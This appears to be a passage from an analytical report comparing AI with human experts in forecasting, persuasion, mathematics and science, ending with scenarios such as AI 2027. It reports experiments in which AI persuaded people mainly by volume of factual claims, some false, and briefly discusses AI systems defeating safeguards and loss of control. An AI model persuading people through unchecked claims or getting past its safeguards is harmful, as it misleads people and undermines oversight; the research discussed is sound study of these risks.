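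As an example of such judgement, Good Judgment cites a Financial Times test on American interest rates, in which an AI system only equalled the market. Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI was below 90% for a time. The cut happened, but one success of this kind is very weak evidence. If the market was at 92%, its Brier score was only 0.0064 worse than the superforecasters' perfect score. If there had been no cut, the superforecasters would have scored 1, the worst possible result, and the market about 0.85. Good Judgment says its forecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions, which would be much better evidence.

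Short horizons are a more serious limitation. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, from earlier in 2026, notes that the questions resolved so far are mostly short-term and rich in data. AI can look up a hundred years of temperatures faster than any person, but a government may want to know how a new regime will behave over the next decade. The post also quotes a forecaster's warning that if enough AI systems enter, one will eventually beat the human score by chance.

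Alexander accepts much of this in a later Astral Codex Ten essay, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. He writes that AI now equals or beats top human forecasters on traditional questions, but that nobody has shown the same for long-term forecasts or for conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. AI did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The institute is now studying questions of cause and effect with the strategy game Freeciv, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens.

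### How far above people a forecaster could go

For the dispute about superintelligence, whether AI matches the best human forecasters matters less than whether it keeps improving after that. In his July essay, Alexander calls Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction "a great test case". If AI forecasters level off near the best people, he thinks the human level may be special in other skills too. If they keep improving, he thinks we should expect AI to do the same in other skills. He thinks we will have a good idea within a year and a decisive answer within two.

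Daniel Reeves disagreed on both points in AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*. He expects AI forecasters to become only slightly superhuman over the next couple of years, because most events people want to predict are nearly chaotic, like next month's weather. A study he co-wrote on American football, baseball and film revenues found that prediction markets were barely better than polls or very simple statistical models.

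But Reeves denies that such a ceiling would support Narayanan and Kapoor's wider view. He expects AI to become far better than people at most things, with forecasting as an exception. He writes that inferring from forecasting that superintelligence won't matter would be like inferring it from AI's failure to beat people at Candy Land, a children's board game of pure luck. I think he is right that forecasting results could count against their view more than for it. If AI went far beyond human teams at forecasting, Narayanan and Kapoor would clearly be wrong about that field, but if it levelled off, we would learn little about chemistry or engineering.

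In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander replied that sports are a misleading comparison because leagues deliberately match teams of similar strength. Markets in the sports study improved on a guess of 50% by about 0.04 Brier points, while Metaculus's professionals improve on it by about 0.13. This is good evidence that world events are easier to predict than football, but it measures only how well people already forecast, so it doesn't show how much better anyone could do.

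Alexander gives about a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond the best people. To estimate how far, he uses a scale on which an average person scores about 0, the best AI forecaster 30, a professional 35 and a perfect forecaster 100. He tries three guesses about the remaining gap between people and the best possible AI. The third column below gives the average forecast such an AI would make for events that a market puts at 50% and that do happen. The last column gives the Brier score this implies if the AI is well calibrated. The market's score is 0.25.

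| The remaining gap is like the one between... | Highest AI score | Average forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple statistical models and prediction markets | 56 | 54% | 0.23 |
| Ordinary superforecasters and Samotsvety, an elite team | 65 | 56% | 0.22 |
| Chess champions and chess programs | 85 | 62% | 0.19 |

Alexander says that these figures come from very rough arithmetic, and the answer depends on the comparison chosen. They still show that even an AI as far above people as a chess program would remain very uncertain about the future. It could make a fortune in markets, where a small edge pays off many times over, but it could not plan a long campaign and count on each step working.

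An accurate forecast also gives nobody power unless people act on it. Alexander asked two AI forecasters about the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, a goal of his own movement. One put the chance at 1% and the other at 2.2%. He decided they were probably not good at this kind of question.

### The forecasting prediction as worded

By the autumn of 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor's first prediction still held, but narrowly. No live comparison had shown AI meaningfully outperforming a team of trained forecasters. The most careful comparison put the human team slightly ahead, but its margin of error included a small AI lead. The Cup's results favored AI, but it ranked individual entrants and had few questions.

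The prediction may soon be disproved. It has no end date, and the bots' deficit on Metaculus fell from 20 points to about 1 in a year. To disprove it, an AI team would have to beat a team of professionals on a large set of geopolitical questions. The spring tournament measured the gap to within about 3.6 points using 99 questions. If forecasts continued to vary as much, measuring the gap to within 1 point would take about 1,300 questions.

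Many top forecasters now use AI to find information, so Metaculus may partly be comparing AI with people who use AI. A team with a full AI forecaster could copy its forecasts, as a chess player could copy an engine's moves, so the prediction is only interesting if "simple automated tools" means something less capable, such as a search engine or a spreadsheet.

The prediction rests on the idea that people are close to the limit, which has not been tested. We would see parity if people and AI had both reached a ceiling, but also if AI were passing the human level on its way up. Narayanan and Kapoor restated their thesis in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), before any of the 2026 results, and plan to publish a book in 2027.

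### Debate champions and canvassers against AI

The evidence on persuasion is more one-sided. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text, typically for 14 minutes, with a person or an AI model that argued for the proposal, without being told which, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

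The researchers gave the human experts a good chance. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. After losing, 43 of them came back for coaching. They practised against the AI, saw how persuasive each of their conversations had been, and could look up what the AI would have written at any point.

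| Persuaders | Number | Change in agreement compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

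AI changed people's agreement by about 13 points, more than 1.5 times as much as the debaters did before coaching. In the first two experiments, none of the 275 human persuaders had a higher estimated effect than AI. Of the people who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person.

Most of these effects had faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. In this smaller follow-up group, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. A single conversation with an AI evidently doesn't give anyone lasting control over what people think.

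### Why AI won the conversations

AI wrote an average of 294 words per reply and took less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took 95 seconds. The second experiment also included AI models that had to write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters. Under those limits, AI's advantage over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of about 1.7.

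AI seems to have been more persuasive mainly because it made more factual claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 per conversation, and the restricted AI about 12. Across the groups of persuaders, human and AI, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well. The number of accurate claims predicted it less well, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

This is what we would expect on the scale view. At the same reply length and speed, AI argued about as well as a coached champion. Its advantage is at least new in practice, because a debater typing at the observed rate would need over eight minutes to write one reply as long as the AI's. Debaters might do better if five of them each wrote part of the reply, or if one pasted in paragraphs written the day before. But Hackenburg and colleagues disabled pasting to keep out AI-generated text, and each human persuader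 worked alone. They therefore did not test the teams with simple tools that Narayanan and Kapoor particularly had in mind.

The experiments tested only typed conversations between strangers. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, but here they had to type instead of speak. A doctor whom a patient has trusted for years might do much better than any of the people in the table.

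### Whether giving to charity is against one's interest

The fourth experiment tested whether AI could persuade people to give away money, not just change their opinions. After a conversation with AI or with one of 18 canvassers, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased donations by an average of 6.6 pence and AI by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

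If self-interest means only money, AI has clearly outperformed trained people at persuading others to act against it, and the second prediction is false. But by that definition, parents act against their interest whenever they buy their children shoes. People who give 21 pence to a charity may care more about children than about the money. Narayanan and Kapoor made this objection in 2025 to an earlier test, in which AI models tried to get people to give up a £20 bonus to charity. They noted that people often donate voluntarily, and that such tests don't show whether AI could persuade someone to do something dangerous.

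Narayanan and Kapoor's second prediction, as worded, remains untested. They supported it with the claim that people are close to the limit in persuasion generally. Hackenburg and colleagues have shown that this claim is wrong for text conversations between strangers about policy, unless slow typing is one of the minor human weaknesses that the prediction was meant to allow for.

A better test would remove the good cause. Researchers could let people choose between £2 and £1 for themselves, with no other consequences, and have AI systems and experienced salespeople argue for the £1. There are few honest arguments for taking less money, so supplying more facts might help much less than it did with policy. Criminals already persuade people to act against their own interests, with greater harm, when they talk someone into emptying a bank account. Comparing the success rates of human and automated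 fraud would come closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind than measuring donations to charity.

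## Whether AI results in mathematics and science go beyond what people could reach

Open problems in mathematics allow a clearer comparison between people and AI than persuasion does. Mathematicians have tried to solve them, sometimes for generations, and a computer can check many of the answers, so nobody has to judge how good they are. AI systems solved a large number of these problems in 2026. If the new-capabilities view is right, AI should succeed where decades of human effort failed. But the results could also fit the scale view, if the systems found the answers by searching existing knowledge more widely and cheaply than people can.

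### A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn a few numbers into new ones using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. For example, one map sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x* + *y*², *y*), and another undoes it by sending (*x*, *y*) to (*x* − *y*², *y*). A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks space near each point, and in this example it is 1 everywhere. The German mathematician Ott-Heinrich Keller proposed in 1939 that whenever the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, some polynomial map undoes the original.

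On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on social media that the conjecture was false. Using Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, he had found a map of three variables, which *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) writes out as

*f*₁ = (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)

*f*₂ = *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)

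*f*₃ = 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The determinant is −2 everywhere, so if the conjecture were true, the map would be reversible. But the map sends three points, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). It can't be reversed, because an inverse would have to send that one point back to all three.

Anyone who remembers school algebra can check the three points. For the second one, the last formula gives 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0, as it should. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz checked the whole result with Isabelle, a program that verifies each step of a proof (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026). Others posted independent checks the same day. Roytburg reports that the verification was complete before the mathematician Kevin Buzzard woke up in London the next morning (*Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and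 very unsettling change’*, 2026).

It was much less clear how the model found the map. According to Ramos and colleagues, the announcement credited a colleague, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question and Claude with work that led to the map. People therefore chose the problem, but other mathematicians could not tell where the formula had come from by looking at it.

*Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) reports that the mathematician Terence Tao thought a brute-force search was very unlikely to have found the example, because a general map of this size has to satisfy far more equations than it has coefficients. The map consists of three polynomials with 120 terms each, so it has 360 coefficients to choose. Its determinant has 1,330 terms, and all of them except the constant have to cancel out, which gives 1,329 equations. Even if every coefficient could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be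 about 10¹⁷² maps to try, more than the number of legal positions in Go.

### Checking an answer and finding one

Mathematicians understood the counterexample quickly. According to *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026), one mathematician published an infinite family of similar maps the next day, and another explained the geometry behind them three days later. Gao then extended the construction to every number of variables above two, with Claude helping on the proofs. In September, van den Essen, who had been working on the conjecture since 1985, showed how to find a counterexample with very simple mathematics and no AI (*An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026).

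These papers show that people can understand the result and could in principle have found it. They are much weaker evidence that people would have found it soon, because by September mathematicians already knew that a counterexample existed, that three variables were enough, and what one looked like. Van den Essen had worked for 41 years without that information.

Hints of this kind also help AI systems. *Small Counterexamples to the Gaussian Moments Conjecture* (2026) describes how a person told ChatGPT that the Jacobian conjecture was false and asked whether a related conjecture might therefore have a small counterexample. ChatGPT found one in four variables without further help. Claude found one in three variables after seeing ChatGPT's counterexample.

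The difference between checking a proof and finding one also limits what we can learn about superintelligence from mathematics. People with unlimited time could write out every possible string of symbols, shortest first, and check whether each one proves a given statement. They would eventually reach any proof that a machine can find, without following the machine's program. So no proof that people can check is new in principle, in the strict sense used here. It is more useful to ask how long mathematicians would have needed to find the proof themselves, but nobody can now test this for a problem that AI has already solved.

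The 87 years between Keller's paper and the counterexample probably overstate how hard people had looked for one. SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula* says that many mathematicians, including Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner, claimed to have proved the conjecture, and that every argument contained a subtle error. That work went into trying to prove a false statement rather than looking for a counterexample. Computer checks had covered maps of two variables up to degree 100, but the new example has three variables, and the two-variable case is still open. When most mathematicians wrongly expect a conjecture to be true, adding more who expect the same does little to correct the error.

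The counterexample still surprised people who had spent their careers on the subject. It resembles Yudkowsky's example of an air conditioner in 1517, which people could not have recognised in advance but could have learned to understand, whereas a chimpanzee could not learn to understand a railway timetable.

### Sixty-eight problems on a fixed budget

We can learn little from a single famous success about how often AI can do such things. *FrontierMath Erdős* is a benchmark designed to measure this. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester keeps a list of them. Some turned out to be easy and had stayed open because hardly anyone had tried them. Of the 652 problems still open in August 2026, Bloom picked 68 that he considered especially difficult and interesting.

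In Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), five models each got one attempt at every problem, with up to 72 hours and $300 of computing. They had no internet access, only a library of mathematics papers and some software. They had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four solved none.

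Epoch also gave Astra extra attempts, often with larger budgets. Counting these, it solved five problems at least once.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each problem solved. Each success looks cheap on its own because its price excludes the failed attempts, which made up most of the total.

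The attempts also give some evidence about whether AI succeeds by trying many times. If each attempt has an independent probability *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

Five attempts at a problem will succeed at least once 87% of the time if each has a one-in-three chance, but only 0.5% of the time if each has a one-in-a-thousand chance. Astra solved two problems on every attempt, while another 172 attempts at unsolved problems all failed. The problems clearly differed in difficulty for Astra, and a few more tries at the hard ones would probably not have helped, though a much larger search might have. If each of those 172 attempts had a 1% chance of success, all of them would fail about 18% of the time.

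Having to write proofs in Lean makes the test harder than just solving the problem. When an OpenAI model disproved another of Erdős's conjectures earlier in 2026, its argument was 18 pages long, but the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines because it had to include a proof of a deep result missing from Lean's library.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, lists 17 of the 68 problems, a quarter, as solved by 29 October. None had a known answer about two months before. Many of the new solutions came from an OpenAI release earlier in October.

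### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, most of them the work of an unreleased AI model. They cover 372 groups of results across most areas of mathematics. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27%. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems the model tried. The true share could be somewhat higher, since OpenAI left out minor results.

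OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing per result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive consumer service. Leech and colleagues very roughly convert this to between $100 and $1,000. If failed attempts cost the same, the 4,000 problems cost $400,000 to $4 million in total, or about $1,700 to $17,000 per full solution. Even $17,000 is less than a junior researcher's annual salary. These estimates exclude the cost of developing the model, and the most famous results needed far more computing.

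About 42% of the main results came with a complete Lean proof. The other papers depend on ordinary checking by people. According to a Retraction Watch count cited in Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, OpenAI withdrew three papers on 7 October because of a sign error and revised 14 others. The error was in one paper, and the other two relied on its construction. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) says outside experts noticed the error, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's claim that its own audit did.

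Those 17 papers are about 2% of the release, but the overall error rate is unknown because most of the other papers had received little scrutiny. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but some to contain serious mistakes. Infobae also reports that he asked OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems the model failed to solve.

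Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement someone typed in, but it doesn't check whether that statement matches the original problem. Suppose a careless formalisation of "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes" defined every number above 1 as prime. Lean would accept a trivial proof, since every even number above 2 is the sum of two equal halves that are each above 1, and the real problem would remain open. Nobody had confirmed that all the formal statements matched the original problems when Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release.

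One of the most striking results concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly prime numbers are spaced. The relevant zeros lie in a strip of complex numbers with real parts between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis says they are all on the centre line, at 1/2. Mathematicians had previously excluded zeros only from a narrowing sliver at the strip's edges. The model's 199-page paper excludes all zeros with real parts above 7/8 and, by symmetry, below 1/8, which clears a quarter of the strip. The Lean statement of the result is nine lines long and uses a standard definition of the function, so there is little room for it to differ from the paper's claim, and someone outside OpenAI has repeated the check.

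Experts disagree about how original the argument is. According to Leech and colleagues, the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. But the number theorist Frank Calegari wrote that nobody had imagined proving such a strong result without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI says the result did not come from its standard procedure, so the three-hour average can't be used to estimate its cost.

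### Claims with larger searches and weaker records

In September, OpenAI had announced that the same model showed that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down by giving infinite speeds. This would resolve one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth $1 million. The result is about the equations, and nobody expects real water to behave this way. Quanta Magazine reports that 10,000 AI agents did the work, directed by OpenAI's mathematicians. It took about 88 hours. If every agent ran the whole time, that is about 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of continuous work by one agent.

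How much people contributed to this result is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the proof after learning of a method that he and Alpöge had been using on a related problem. Scientific American reports that OpenAI denied this. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that the proof's Lean code does not correspond to the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, but a different one from the paper's.

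OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October. One is a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how fast any algorithm can solve certain logic problems. The company published this proof with Lean code, and two of the researchers who proposed the hypothesis in 1999 joined the group examining it. SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* quotes them as saying that taking part does not certify the result. Another claim, about the mathematical foundations of a theory in particle physics, depends on a 1,147-page proof that OpenAI has shown only to a committee of five physicists.

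An earlier set of ten results, announced by OpenAI in August, included a proof that some groups are not "sofic". Groups are mathematical structures that describe symmetry. A group is sofic if finite structures can approximate it in a certain way, and whether every infinite group is sofic was a long-standing question. Francesco Fournier-Facio told Scientific American that two recent papers by people showed that human progress on the problem had not stalled, and that OpenAI's first press release left them out. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes a report that two publicly available models later proved the same result in an ordinary chat.

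The table below sorts the main results by the grades of novelty used throughout this report. The grades are necessarily judgements about when people would have found the same results.

| Result | State of checking | Most plausible grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that are not sofic | Lean proof | New in cost | Human papers had recently come close |
| Erdős problems 74 and 126 | Lean proofs | New in cost | Significant, but within reach of a good specialist with time |
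| Jacobian counterexample | Several independent checks | New in practice | Unsolved since 1939, though few may have looked for a counterexample |
| Zeros of the zeta function | Lean proof, repeated outside OpenAI | New in practice | Experts did not expect it on its own |
| Navier–Stokes breakdown | Lean proof that differs from the paper | New in practice, if it holds | A century of agent time in four days; human contribution disputed |
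| Foundations of particle theory | Proof not public | None yet | Outsiders cannot judge it |

### Wide search or better ideas

On the scale view, these results come from a cheap search over methods people had already developed. A mathematician usually knows one or two fields well and can seriously attempt only a few hard problems in a decade. The model attempted about 4,000 and could use techniques from every field on each one. In an area with thousands of open problems and perhaps a few dozen specialists, some problems are probably unsolved only because nobody with the right combination of knowledge has worked on them for a month. The zeta function argument, which combines two known methods, and the discovery of non-sofic groups both fit this description.

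A supporter of the new-capabilities view can point out that many of the problems were not neglected. Leech and colleagues say that the release includes apparent proofs for 90 of the 500 most important open problems on one list, although AI systems compiled that list. Only 78 of the 372 results are counterexamples, which a search might find by luck, and most of the others are general proofs. The time per problem is also evidence against the view that the model simply did more work. A person who spent three hours on each of 4,000 problems would need six working years, and would be very unlikely to solve 234 of them. The comparison is rough because three hours of ChatGPT Pro may include many lines of reasoning run in parallel, but the model must achieve more per hour than a person would.

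That advantage could come more from knowledge than from reasoning. Someone of average ingenuity who remembered every published paper might also solve many problems in three hours. Such memory is partly a difference in quality, as the discussion of digital minds suggested.

To help separate the two explanations, researchers could record how many people had worked on each problem, and for how long, before AI attempted it. Lack of attention would explain most of AI's success if it mainly solved problems that few people had tried, but little if it solved heavily studied problems just as often. Funders could also divide a set of open problems at random, give AI one half and pay teams of specialists to work on the other half for a year without AI. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* calls for a set of problems fixed in advance, with every failure counted. Epoch's benchmark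 already does this for AI, but has no human teams for comparison.

If mathematicians later find that methods from AI proofs solve other problems, the systems are adding ideas as well as answers. Other researchers were building on the zeta result within days of the October release. But many papers are hard to read. Infobae reports that a colleague of Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. Bad writing can make an ordinary idea incomprehensible, so a paper's difficulty alone is not evidence that it contains a superhuman idea.

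### Regularities too complex for people to state

An AI proof is within human reach in principle as long as people can check each step, but AI results in science might not be. In a 2026 post on Noahpinion, Noah Smith proposes that nature contains "cloud laws", regularities that technology can exploit but that are too diffuse and complex for any person to grasp or explain. He writes that researchers in natural language processing spent decades looking for simple rules of human communication with little success, and that language models then learned to communicate without anyone discovering the rules. He suspects that economies, plasmas and turbulent air may work similarly.

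The proposal directly conflicts with the idea that a large enough group of people can match any AI. People can work together on a pattern only if they can describe it to one another, so adding more researchers may not help if nobody can put the pattern into words or an equation.

Language is a doubtful example, however. Children learn to use the patterns of a language without being able to state them, so such patterns were never beyond people. Smith's stronger claim requires a pattern that people can neither state nor use.

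Weather forecasting is a good test because it has a long record of predictions that anyone can check. Since Richardson's trial, forecasters have calculated the weather from the laws of physics. GraphCast, a program that Google DeepMind presented in 2023, learned from 39 years of weather records instead and contains no physical equations. It predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from its state now and six hours ago. Repeating this step 40 times gives a ten-day forecast, which takes under a minute on a single specialised chip. The best physical forecasts, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, needed a supercomputer, yet GraphCast was more accurate on about 90% of 1,380 measures. In February 2025 the European Centre began running its own machine-learned model alongside its physical one.

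GraphCast stores what it learned in about 37 million numbers, and nobody can read a law of weather from them. In that respect it fits Smith's description. But the physical forecasts it beat were also good, and they came from equations that fit on a page, so people could already exploit most of the same regularities without GraphCast. GraphCast also depended on a physical model, because its training records combined observations with that model's calculations, which filled in the places and heights where nobody had taken measurements.

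A learned model may still capture something that the equations miss in practice. Most clouds are smaller than the grid squares of a global physical model, so forecasters represent them with approximate rules that introduce errors. A model trained on past weather records can correct for these errors even if nobody knows the correct rule. What it learns about how clouds behave might explain its gain over physical forecasts, but that gain is modest compared with what physics alone achieves.

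Protein structure prediction gives Smith better support. In a regular blind test, researchers predict the shapes of proteins that laboratories have determined but not yet published. For about a decade up to 2016, the best methods scored around 40 out of 100 on the hardest proteins. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 scored 87 in 2020. Biologists already knew one of the clues it uses: two parts of a protein that change together during evolution often touch. That knowledge had not been enough to predict the hardest structures well, and nobody has since turned what AlphaFold learned into rules that a person could apply.

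People could still find any one of these shapes by experiment, though it often took months or years, and AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 structures they had found this way. By 2022 DeepMind had published predictions, of varying reliability, for about 200 million proteins. Laboratories had taken roughly half a century to determine 200,000 structures, and at that average rate they would need another 50,000 years to do the rest.

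## What each view predicts for growth, the pace of AI progress and risk

A predicted protein shape helps a patient only after somebody has used it to make a drug, tested the drug and persuaded doctors to prescribe it. People who agree about what AI can do may therefore disagree about how soon it will change incomes, jobs or governments. Two forecasts from April 2025 span most of the range of views. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect these changes to take decades. *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, describes AI surpassing people at virtually every task within about two years.

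The table shows the forecasts that best fit each view. Supporters of a view don't have to accept every forecast listed for it. Noah Smith, for example, thinks AI could transform production even if machines never become much cleverer than people.

| | New-capabilities view expects | What would count against it | Scale view expects | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | A sharp break from the past once machines out-invent whole organisations | Such systems work in many industries for years and growth stays near 2% | Gradual gains over decades, possibly large in total | Growth several times as fast within a few years |
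| Pace of AI research | Each generation of AI speeds up the next | AI does nearly all the research, yet progress keeps its old pace | Faster research until experiments, data or chips hold it back | Progress keeps accelerating with the same staff and chips |
| Employment | People lose their advantage in nearly all intellectual work, including new kinds | People keep such jobs long after machines outperform them at most tasks | Some occupations shrink, and people move to supervision and other work | Machines take over new tasks as fast as people think of them |
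| Leading developer's advantage | A small lead grows until rivals can't catch up | Rivals stay only months behind even after AI takes over research | Rivals copy quickly, and many firms sell similar systems | One developer pulls years ahead |
| Loss of control | Ordinary safeguards fail against a system that plans better than its guards | Far more capable systems still can't get past well-run safeguards | Audits, monitoring and limits on access work, and people cause most of the harm | AI systems repeatedly defeat good safeguards and people can't stop them |

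### From invention to everyday use

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological change into stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is one person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider spread of that use through society. They argue that the economy benefits only at the later stages, so a sudden advance in a laboratory need not cause sudden change elsewhere.

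Safety concerns slow the adoption of AI in the most consequential uses. Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 uses of systems that predict people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Newer models can fail in ways that tests miss. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in the tests it was partly detecting the doctors' diagnoses.

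Organisations also have to change. Electricity did little for measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners did not gain much from it until they redesigned whole factories around production lines, and they then had to hire and train workers differently.

Developers also need experience from real use. AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because each version had to drive safely before developers could use it in harder conditions and collect new data. Much of the knowledge in an organisation is unwritten, so developers may have to repeat this process in every industry, or even every firm.

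According to a survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. They put the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points.

In its reply, the AI Futures Project argues that the boldest users determine the speed of adoption, and that hospitals buying sepsis tools are among the most cautious. It cites one study that found 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another that found AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. These figures count anyone who uses AI at all, a measure Narayanan and Kapoor distrust, but they suggest that many professionals don't wait for their institutions to adopt AI.

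The group also points out that some teenagers can drive passably after 10 or 20 hours of practice. AI systems that learned that efficiently would need far less experience on the road. But a teenager has spent sixteen years watching how objects and people move, so the comparison understates how much experience driving takes. Even so, Narayanan and Kapoor don't show that machines must always need more practice than people.

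The AI Futures Project's forecast doesn't depend on most of the economy adopting AI quickly. The group thinks adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces matters most. AI companies already use their own newest models, and little regulation limits this.

### AI 2027 and its record

In *AI 2027*, AI systems take over coding and then AI research at a leading American company. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) describes what follows as an arms race between the United States and China, with corporate espionage and a build-up of weapons. Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, said in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they wanted it to be as plausible as such a detailed story could be. A vaguer story would have been more likely to come true but harder to check.

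The scenario was faster than its authors' median forecasts. When they published it, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could do virtually everything as well as top human experts was 2028, and Lifland's and Thomas Larsen's was 2031. By November 2025, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2030, Lifland's to 2035 and Larsen's to 2033.

The AI Futures Project estimated in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. In August 2026, it raised this estimate to between 70% and 90%. At 75%, the scenario's "automated coder" would arrive in mid-2027. The group defines an automated coder as an AI so useful for coding that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give it up.

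The apparent improvement may come partly from the group removing some older predictions from the comparison. The group was also grading its own forecast, partly with its own estimates of how much AI speeds up research. The scenario put Chinese models six months behind the best American ones, which is close to the measured gap of about seven months. It also had China combining its AI projects into one national effort by mid-2026, which has not happened. The group thinks Anthropic and OpenAI are less secure than the scenario's leading company.

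The authors' simplest forecasting method uses "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. They assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that uplift is now 2, that uplift minus one doubles every 5 months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The time remaining is then

5 × log₂[(20 − 1)/(2 − 1)] ≈ 21 months

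Counting from August 2026, this gives May 2028. The starting figure is uncertain. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2 in a study of developers, though it thinks this is too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. If uplift were 1.04, the same formula would give about 44 months, or the spring of 2030. Even a very pessimistic estimate of current uplift therefore delays the forecast by only two years, because the forecast depends mostly on the assumption of steady doubling.

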